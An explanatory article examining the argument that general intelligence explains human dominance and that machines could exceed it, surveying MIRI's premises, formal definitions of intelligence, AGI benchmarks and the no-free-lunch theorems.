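# The general-intelligence argument: human dominance, general reasoning and smarter-than-human AI

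## The argument step by step

Proponents of the general-intelligence argument in AI safety attribute humans' dominance over other species to one broad mental ability, and conclude that machines could have more of it than humans do. *Why AI Safety?*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, gives a compact version. It attributes human dominance mainly to skill at reasoning, planning and doing science. MIRI calls this capacity "general" intelligence because people did not have to evolve separate modules for theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery.

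A domain is a field of problems with its own facts and skills, such as chess, surgery or protein chemistry. A module is a mental or software mechanism that serves only one domain, as a spider's web-building instinct does. Natural selection can shape a module for a task only if ancestors faced that task, or something close to it, over many generations. People now debug software and repair heart valves, which their distant ancestors never did, so these skills must rest on changes that evolution favoured for other reasons. Humans also share most of their evolutionary history with chimpanzees, so MIRI concludes that the relatively small set of adaptations separating the two species must make all these kinds of work possible at once.

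Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Smarter-than-human AI would surpass the best humans in general problem-solving, above all in science and engineering. With those terms in hand, the argument comes apart into seven premises:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. The main cause is the human ability to reason, plan and do science.
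3. That ability is general: it works in domains that played no part in human evolution.
4. Few biological changes since the common ancestor with chimpanzees produced it.
5. Machines can have it.
6. The human level is no ceiling for machines.
7. A machine needs neither consciousness (subjective experience) nor human-like emotion to have it.

All seven concern ability. Whether such a system would harm people depends on further premises about its goals, which MIRI lists separately.

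### How the idea developed

*The Power of Intelligence*, a MIRI essay by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky dated 1 January 2007, presents the argument as a fable. Predators grow claws and prey grow armour, one species turns poisonous and another evolves to tolerate the poison, and nobody wins. Then soft creatures with none of these weapons appear, and they eventually build fighter jets and learn to alter DNA. An observer who looked only at their fingers would have thought this impossible. Yudkowsky attributed human achievements to a single capacity: "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". He granted that science had not settled how the trick works.

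He also used the word "intelligence" more broadly than most people do. When people objected that success takes charisma as well as brains, he replied that charisma comes from the brain. He answered the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by saying that it took intelligence to invent guns. This meaning is much broader than the reasoning, planning and science of MIRI's overview, and the difference creates a problem for premise 2.

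The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same claim about human history. In *Superintelligence*, a short reply to a question from the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) credited human dominance to the ingenuity of human brains rather than to muscles or teeth. In a book with the same title, Bostrom (2014) added a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He warned that the fate of humans could come to depend in the same way on a machine with greater general intelligence. The comparison illustrates what is at stake if such a machine exists, but it is not evidence that anyone can build one.

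Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, set out the idea as explicit claims in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). It begins with the general human ability to solve problems, then considers the prospect of machines that have far more of it, and pairs each claim with opposing views and a short reply. That makes it the most useful of the early statements for anyone looking for weaknesses in the argument.

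In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose first chapter is titled *Humanity's Special Power*. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, their online supplement to that chapter, starts with a falcon that dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale that dives miles deep. Humans have outdone both in metal vehicles, despite having no instinct for flying or deep diving. Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree, and consider one intelligence more general than another if it can "predict and steer" in a wider range of environments. They admit that there is no mature formal theory behind the phrase.

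*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in Reason, objects to the word "steer" in the definition of intelligence. The reviewer argues that understanding the world and acting on it are distinct capacities, and that a definition combining them assumes, without argument, that every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world. This is a serious objection to the step from ability to danger. It is a weaker objection to the seven premises, because a system that only understood chemistry better than any chemist would still matter a great deal to chemistry.

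### A gap between species, not between people

In the general-intelligence argument, "intelligence" means the mental ability that nearly all humans have and chimpanzees lack. The word usually refers to differences between people, such as who does better at school or on an IQ test. Psychologists summarise the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests in a statistic called the g factor. The shared ability and the differences could each exist without the other. If everyone had exactly the same mental ability, there would be no differences for a g factor to summarise, but people would still build hospitals. Similarly, some pigeons could be better than others at every mental test without being any more able to learn surgery.

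In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and plenty of room to the right. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates the idea that, measured by evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure or performance on various tasks, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial.

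Task performance is the doubtful item on that list. Most people have never produced a new result in physics, so on that task the average person does no better than a chimpanzee. Brain structure and evolutionary time are less doubtful. The mismatch between brain structure and performance may even help the argument, because if a slight difference between two brains can accompany a huge difference in scientific output, a machine might not need to be very far beyond the human brain to outdo human science.

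*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that minds cannot all be ranked on a single scale. On its view, a system with outstanding general intelligence may still fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and a high IQ test score does not justify conclusions about anything beyond that kind of test. The general-intelligence argument is compatible with this. In *The Problem*, a later statement of its position, MIRI itself expects weaker AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. "Smarter than human" then has to mean better at a wide range of scientific and engineering work, even if the system fails in odd ways elsewhere.

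### What would count as evidence

Human dominance (premise 1) is the least controversial step. The relevant evidence is ecological, such as how much land people have converted, how many habitats they occupy, and which species survive only because people protect them. A sceptic could count individuals instead and conclude that bacteria dominate, but the argument requires only the kind of dominance that humans have over gorillas.

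It is much harder to show that reasoning is the main cause (premise 2). *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the argument, points out that human dominance is a sample of one. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards but don't control them, and leopards kill them fairly often. So a little more intelligence does not reliably bring a little more control. A proponent has to say that intelligence brings control only past some threshold, and one species is weak evidence for that.

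Another possible cause is cooperation. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes a theory, which the magazine calls speculative, that small bands of hunter-gatherers first became good at working together, and that this set off the changes that led to language and culture. Bostrom gave the opposite causal order in 2009, with brains responsible for complex social organisation. Cases where people with similar brains had very different stocks of shared knowledge could help decide between the two accounts. Yudkowsky's wide sense of "intelligence" could include cooperation, since it also happens in brains. But premise 2 would then claim little more than that something about human brains made the difference, and a machine would need the social part of intelligence too.

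One objection to generality (premise 3) is that people have only a collection of special-purpose modules, so there is no general ability for a computer to acquire. Soares attributed versions of this view to the economist Robin Hanson and found it implausible given how readily people master domains foreign to their ancestors. Both sides can accept that the mind has parts. Soares allowed for a number of different interacting faculties, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) had already described general intelligence as a system of interdependent, internally specialised processes. The main question is whether people use the same parts for physics and surgery. Relevant evidence includes correlations between test scores, brain injuries that destroy one skill and spare another, and transfer, which is improvement in one domain caused by learning in another.

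The evidence that few biological changes were enough (premise 4) comes from fossils, genomes and brain anatomy. Soares argued that the building blocks must already have been present in chimpanzees, because the genus *Homo* split from other genera only about 2.8 million years ago, which is brief for natural selection. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's would cover one, though its author doubts that size alone explains the gap. A study reported by Neuroscience News in May 2025 pointed to rapid shifts in gene regulation rather than changes in protein-coding genes. None of this evidence shows how many changes there were, and a change that evolved quickly could still be very hard for an engineer to copy.

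Soares used premise 4 to suggest that if evolution needed so little, a short list of key insights might let engineers build general intelligence. Developers instead took the approach that AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes. They start with billions of random numbers, the model's weights. A program adjusts each weight slightly according to whether that weight made the correct output more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. The model develops useful behaviour even though nobody has worked out how intelligence operates. The case for machine intelligence therefore depends on premise 4 much less than it did in 2015.

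Two kinds of evidence bear on whether machines can have general intelligence at all (premise 5), and the first is theoretical. Soares reasoned that brains are physical systems and that, if certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis hold (roughly, that a computer can carry out any process that follows definite rules), a computer could reproduce the input and output of any physical system. This argument concerns only what is possible if those versions hold, and doesn't address what resources the computer would need.

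The other kind is the record of actual systems. For a long time these were narrow, meaning that they performed well in one domain and could not work in others. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play checkers. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) reported an emerging consensus that generality was the characteristic AI lacked. They noted that where AI matched or beat people, programmers had deliberately built its competence for a single domain.

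A single AI model can now do many kinds of work. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text on an enormous body of writing, and one such model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a question about proteins. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. MIRI recounts that it started from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days, without training on any human games. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as general-purpose AI that can handle a wide range of tasks.

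Researchers usually measure such systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A high score may reflect how much a system knows or how much it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares advise asking about learning, which is hard to test in a model already trained on a large share of what people have written. The most informative results come from problems unlike anything in the training data.

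The evidence that machine intelligence has no ceiling at the human level (premise 6) comes from domains where machines have already surpassed the best people and from the physical limits of brains and computers. Soares thought it would be as surprising if humans were perfect reasoners as if aeroplanes could not outfly birds.

Premise 7 is a claim only about what problem-solving requires, not about whether AI systems have an inner life. Soares suggested supposing that computers could never have qualia, the felt qualities of experience. That lack would matter here only if it prevented anyone from designing machines that solve problems. On emotion, MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which pursues a win relentlessly and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, without human-like desires. The example is sound but limited, because the rules of chess supply Stockfish's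 goal, whereas a scientist has to judge which question deserves years of work and when to give up on it. Studying patients whose brain injuries have blunted their feelings could help show whether that kind of judgement depends on emotion.

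## Definitions of general intelligence

Some definitions of general intelligence measure what a system can do, and others measure how well it learns. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual routes, so a test of only those routes would favour her. Beth does better on every other trip and could help lay out the streets of another town. A test of performance can reveal Beth's advantage only if it includes unfamiliar trips. A test of learning must also account for how much preparation each person needed.

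### From optimisation to "predict and steer"

Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" in a 2008 blog post (dated 28 October in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later summary on the forum LessWrong). Optimisation means pushing the world towards outcomes that the system ranks highly. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which only played chess, as well as bees and beavers, since bees can't build dams and beavers can't build hives. A person can watch both animals and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which produced all three species but needed millions of real trials.

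Yudkowsky wanted to divide a system's optimisation by the resources it used, or by the optimisation that went into making it. That would count heavily against a modern language model, because training one takes an enormous amount of computation. But he gave no rule for counting domains, or for adding up energy, computing time and earlier design work, so the definition doesn't yield a number.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had settled on "predict and steer" as their definition of intelligence. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all turn another form of energy into motion. Similarly, they count anything that does the work of predicting and steering as intelligent. The stock market does some of this work in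 the narrow domain of share prices, and Stockfish does some on a chessboard.

The mathematics of prediction is well developed. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain has an 80% chance, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An honest forecast of 80% rain and 20% no rain scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A forecast of 100% rain scores 0.8 on average, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong incurs an infinite penalty. Steering has no comparable universal score. Two equally skilled generals may want opposite outcomes, so a judge has to know what each was trying to achieve.

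An objection in Reason is that the definition merges understanding with acting. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two in theory but expect them to occur together in practice, because good predictions about physics require someone to design experiments, carry them out and change the plan when, for example, the magnets are too weak. This is a reasonable argument that a very good predictor needs to do some planning, but it doesn't establish that such a predictor would try to shape the world outside the laboratory.

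None of this mathematics supplies the formal theory of generality that Yudkowsky and Soares admit is missing. They write in the supplement that they cannot quantify "challenges and environments" well enough to make "a wider range" precise. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they reply that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. This analogy answers the objection that an imprecise concept cannot describe a real danger, but it does not help determine how close a particular system is to general intelligence.

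### Legg and Hutter's formula

A formula for generality does exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention it in a note. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in 2007. They began with definitions of intelligence that psychologists and others had written, and found that most came down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopted that wording and called it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The formula is:

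Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment: a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
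- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added together, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

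Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to how well an agent does where the rules are simple. This follows Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more credence. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A system that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.00098), or about 0.226. A system that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets 0.25. The narrow system scores higher overall because the simplest environment carries about two-thirds of the total weight. The most complex environment carries so little that the broad system would lose less than 0.001 if it failed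 there.

The real sum covers infinitely many environments, so narrow systems usually score much lower than in the example with three environments. Legg and Hutter considered Deep Blue, which earns a very high reward in chess and almost none elsewhere. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. They concluded that Deep Blue would score below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one, a ranking most people would find reasonable. But the three-environment example shows that a system can score highly without being general, even under a formula intended to capture generality.

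Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating it by generating environments at random and testing agents in them. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the choice of reference computer, because an environment that needs a long program on one computer may need a much shorter one on another. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference computers, but had no complete solution.

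The formula rewards learning to some extent. An agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so one that works out the rules quickly will usually collect more reward. But Legg and Hutter did not penalize agents for using more computing power or built-in knowledge, as a measure of what Yudkowsky called "efficient" would. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, could not run on any computer.

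Legg and Hutter also left open how well people would do across all computable environments. Much of the human brain handles information from human senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare quite well with people on that scale. The general-intelligence argument requires only that people be general in the world they live in, where physics, surgery and software matter much more than a randomly generated program.

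### Chollet's efficiency of learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects a single scale for all possible minds. People navigate two-dimensional spaces very well, three-dimensional spaces much less well, and four-dimensional spaces hardly at all. Chollet concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks, and that for AI the sensible range is the one people care about.

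He distinguished intelligence from skill. Developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task by writing in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the result may be useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Four things enter into it:

- the scope, meaning the range of tasks;
- the priors, meaning what the system knows about the tasks before it starts;
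- the experience, meaning how much practice it gets;
- the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the new situations differ from that practice.

If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet set this out formally as an exchange between a task and an "intelligent system". The task generates a situation, such as a chess position, and the system produces a "skill program" that responds to it. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which the system uses to revise itself and write a new skill program. This repeats until training ends, and then the final program faces new situations. In this scheme, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system and the finished chess network is only a skill program, so a superb chess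 network could come from a very inefficient learner.

Chollet's definition supports two premises of the general-intelligence argument, though the support is only conceptual. Chollet held that the human mind goes far beyond the tasks that guided its evolution, which restates premise 3. He also saw no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper limit, which is close to premise 6. However, he thought that innate assumptions make human learning efficient, and he cited a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that nobody can learn from data without assumptions.

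To make the test fair, Chollet proposed tasks that draw only on knowledge people are probably born with: that objects persist and move as wholes, that agents pursue goals, and the basics of geometry and of adding and comparing small numbers. He ruled out language and learned symbols such as arrows. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) follows this plan. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

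The definition is hard to apply to systems that start with a lot of knowledge. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has far more than a newborn's grasp of objects and numbers, so a high score alone doesn't show that it learns efficiently. Recent models have nearly saturated the original ARC tasks, but *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles.

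Systems with similar accuracy can also differ more than a thousandfold in measured efficiency, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. However, these gaps come from an analysis of cost, and a system that gives cheap answers may still have needed a lot of experience to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new things still has valuable abilities that a test of learning would miss.

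### Breadth without height

A system could be broad and weak, or strong and narrow. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) devised separate measures for the two. They start with a difficulty rating for each task and plot the share of tasks a system solves at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is its capability. Its generality depends on whether the successes fill up the easy levels before the hard ones:

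spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the solved tasks − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5 and the average difficulty of its successes is 2.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. A second system solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. Its capability is also 5, but the average difficulty of its successes is 5, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. A specialist that does hard tasks in its own field and fails at easy ones elsewhere has this profile. A third system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a capability of only 1, but it is as general as the first.

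This measure applies to a single person, animal or machine, whereas the g factor describes a population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried it on all three. In one test, built from simple reinforcement-learning tasks, the machines were more general than the humans. The researchers also rarely found that generality declined in more capable groups. These results concern abilities the participants already had, not how they acquired them. The results also depend on how difficulty is rated. A system that proves theorems but can't count the chairs in a photograph looks erratic if the ratings reflect what people find hard, but it may look much less erratic if they reflect how much computation each task takes.

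*General intelligence*, a LessWrong article, warns against equating AGI with "human-level AI", because a machine might be highly general and still less capable than a person. Most definitions used to judge current systems nevertheless include a human standard.

### Ten areas and an average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging as a well-educated adult's and it is at least as good at using them. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. Most major intelligence tests are now based on this model. It arranges abilities in levels, with broad ones such as memory above narrow ones such as recalling a list of words. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas, adapted human tests to measure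 each one, and weighted them equally in a total score, where 100% means AGI.

| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
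| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both OpenAI models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. This is a kind of learning, so Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to ask how much a system learns would make this zero the most important number in the table. Here it lowers the total score by only 10 percentage points, as much as a complete inability to hear would. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, so 57% is not an estimate of how close AI is to the standard in late 2026.

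Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average itself. Adding up the areas allows excellent mathematics to make up for a missing memory, whereas in many complex systems the weakest part limits the whole. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one area, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, so a very low score drags down the total. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's ordinary average, a point higher than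 the total in the table.)

The objection to averages is sound, but the replacement is very sensitive to a single zero. GPT-5's memory score of zero would make its geometric mean zero too. Fourati reports 16% instead only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He also notes that the coherence scores are closer than the ordinary averages to the models' results on some hard reasoning benchmarks, but two models are too few to test a measure.

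A completely deaf scientist with full marks in every area except auditory processing, and zero there, would score 90% on the ordinary average and less than 40% on Fourati's formula. Both scores are below 100%, though such a scientist plainly has general intelligence in the sense that separates humans from chimpanzees. Some gaps, such as a failure to learn from experience, weaken the claim that a system is general much more than others do, and no formula that treats all ten areas alike can reflect that.

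### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

The Levels of AGI framework of 2023, one of two schemes proposed by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework placed leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". It placed no public system at "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

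The levels provided terms for describing progress but no set of tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list excludes speed, which makes up a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks.

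Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks should be private, so that no system has been trained on the answers, and the people should be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, researchers would then report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. A system above the median in all ten could match at least half of these adults in every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile could match nearly all of them. The scores are not combined into an overall total, so a high score in reasoning cannot offset a low score in memory.

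The scheme by Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, consists almost entirely of comparisons with people, whereas in 2007 Legg and Hutter had tried to keep every human peculiarity out of their definition. The newer scheme is easier to use in principle, but Burnell and colleagues profiled only three hypothetical systems, because few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition exist yet. They also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and concede that this resembles deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

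### Whether AGI has arrived

In 2026 Chen and colleagues claimed in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Other researchers disagree about much the same systems, and much of the dispute is over which standard to use. GPT-5's public scores include full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. GPT-5 qualifies as AGI if the term means matching an educated adult at many cognitive tasks, but not if it means matching that adult in all ten areas of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, where it got little more than half the marks. The scores can't determine whether GPT-5 meets Chollet's definition, because they don't measure how much training each skill required.

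Aguilera Briones ran a more systematic version of this comparison, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on performance but failed under DeepMind's levels, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme and Chollet's efficiency of learning. It could not be judged under definitions based on replacing human labour, for lack of evidence about jobs. One person chose the definitions, scored them and judged the results, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may already be out of date. Even with better models, though, the definitions would still differ on what to measure. Companies that sell AI systems or raise money by promising AGI also have an interest in which definition people use. Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote each definition and who is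 allowed to change it.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* they say the answer depends on what the term means, and guess that GPT-5 is still less general at reasoning than a human child. Their threshold is smarter-than-human AI, though they accept that top humans might still beat such a system at a few tasks. A system could meet that threshold without a perfect score in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas. It could be unable to process sound, for instance, and still do better chemistry than any chemist. A system could also score 100% and fall well short of the threshold, because that score represents the level of a well-educated adult, who is rarely the best in the world at anything.

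## Mathematical arguments about whether any learner can be general

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that no learner can be general under any definition. They usually rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. If that average is the right measure of generality, humans aren't general either, and premise 3 of the general-intelligence argument is false.

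### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the result for search. A search problem assigns a cost to every candidate solution, such as the length of each possible delivery route. An algorithm tries candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and chooses the next in light of the costs it has found so far. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

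Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible problem f

Here m is the number of candidates tried, d is a particular list of costs, and P is the probability that the algorithm produces exactly that list. The sums are equal for every list, so any score based on the costs has the same average for both algorithms. A method that looks for low costs therefore does no better on average than random search, or even than a method that looks for high costs, because its losses on some problems cancel its gains on others.

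Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, had already proved a counterpart for supervised learning, in which a learner studies labelled examples and then predicts the labels of new ones. A tiny case shows why it holds. Suppose there are four mushrooms, two brown and two white. The learner finds out that one brown mushroom is edible and one white mushroom is poisonous, and has to predict the other two. One rule assumes that mushrooms of the same colour are alike, and a perverse rule assumes that they are opposites. Four combinations are possible:

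| Other brown mushroom | Other white mushroom | Correct predictions if colours are alike | Correct predictions if colours are opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | 1 | 1 |
| edible | poisonous | 2 | 0 |
| poisonous | edible | 0 | 2 |
| poisonous | poisonous | 1 | 1 |

Each rule gets four of its eight predictions right, and so would any other rule, because each unseen mushroom is edible in exactly half of the combinations. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count. With n items, k possible labels and m items already seen, k^(n−m) labellings fit the evidence. Each possible label for an unseen item occurs in k^(n−m−1) of them, or one in k, so seeing more examples doesn't help predict the rest.

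Averaged over the four combinations, a toxicologist would also get half the predictions right, and so would a chimpanzee or a coin toss. Humans and chimpanzees score the same on the theorem's average, so it can't measure the ability that separates them.

### Why the average is misleading

The usual reply is that the average gives every possible world equal weight, whereas real problems have structure. Mushrooms that look alike often belong to the same species and contain the same poisons. An algorithm's expected performance in a particular world is:

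Σ P(f) × (performance on f), summed over every possible problem f

where P(f) is the probability of meeting that problem. If the second row of the mushroom table has a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, the rule that colours are alike is right 80% of the time and the perverse rule 20%.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving things about other weightings. He never claimed that real problems are equally likely. He and Macready had anticipated the reply that real problems have structure, and thought it incomplete. The existence of structure does not justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to match the structure. If the third row of the table had the 70%, the perverse rule would win. All algorithms perform equally well again when averaged over all possible weightings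 of the problems.

Wolpert's example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist holds back part of the data, tests each method on it and picks the one with the fewest errors. In "anti-cross-validation", the scientist would pick the one with the most errors. Proving that cross-validation is better requires an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to formalise. Yet he finds it hard to imagine any scientist preferring anti-cross-validation.

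This is a version of David Hume's problem of induction, which is that past regularities do not logically guarantee future ones. It limits what anyone can prove about learning, whether by humans or computers. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that theorists can justify a learning method only relative to a set of assumptions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the point to AGI and concludes that every notion of general learning depends on the tasks one has in mind. That seems right, and anyone who calls a system general should be able to say over what range of problems. For the general-intelligence argument, the range is the problems of the actual world, including many that human ancestors never met.

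### One learner for many kinds of data

Whether one learner can serve many fields then depends on how much structure those fields share. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) investigated this with the shortest-program measure of complexity that Legg and Hutter used. At most 1 in 512 random strings of bits has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself, so the no-free-lunch average consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to find. To test real data, Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs and tables of data, then used the networks to compress the labels. In most cases the compressed labels were far shorter than a plain list of them, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

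They then gave a convolutional network, a design intended for images, data that had nothing to do with images. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small network to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels in these "pictures" had no special connection, so the design's built-in assumptions about images were wrong. The networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, using a bound on how much worse a rule can do on new examples from the same source:

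error on new data ≤ error in training + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the complexity of the rule in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a rule of 1,000 bits learned from 100,000 examples, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points with 99% confidence. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the limit rises to about 19 points. The bounds for the actual networks came close to their measured errors.

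The bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because a simple rule would almost never fit random labels. Wolpert warns against treating such bounds as proof that one algorithm beats another on unseen items, because proving that again requires an assumption about the problems. But Goldblum and colleagues support their case with evidence about real datasets as well as the bound.

Language models are also biased toward simplicity. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, assigned higher probabilities to repetitive sequences. So at least part of the bias comes from the network's design rather than from human writing.

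Goldblum and colleagues also questioned the habit of choosing a small model for a small dataset and a large model for a large one. They combined a small image network with a large one and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, so there was no need to choose a network to suit the size of the dataset.

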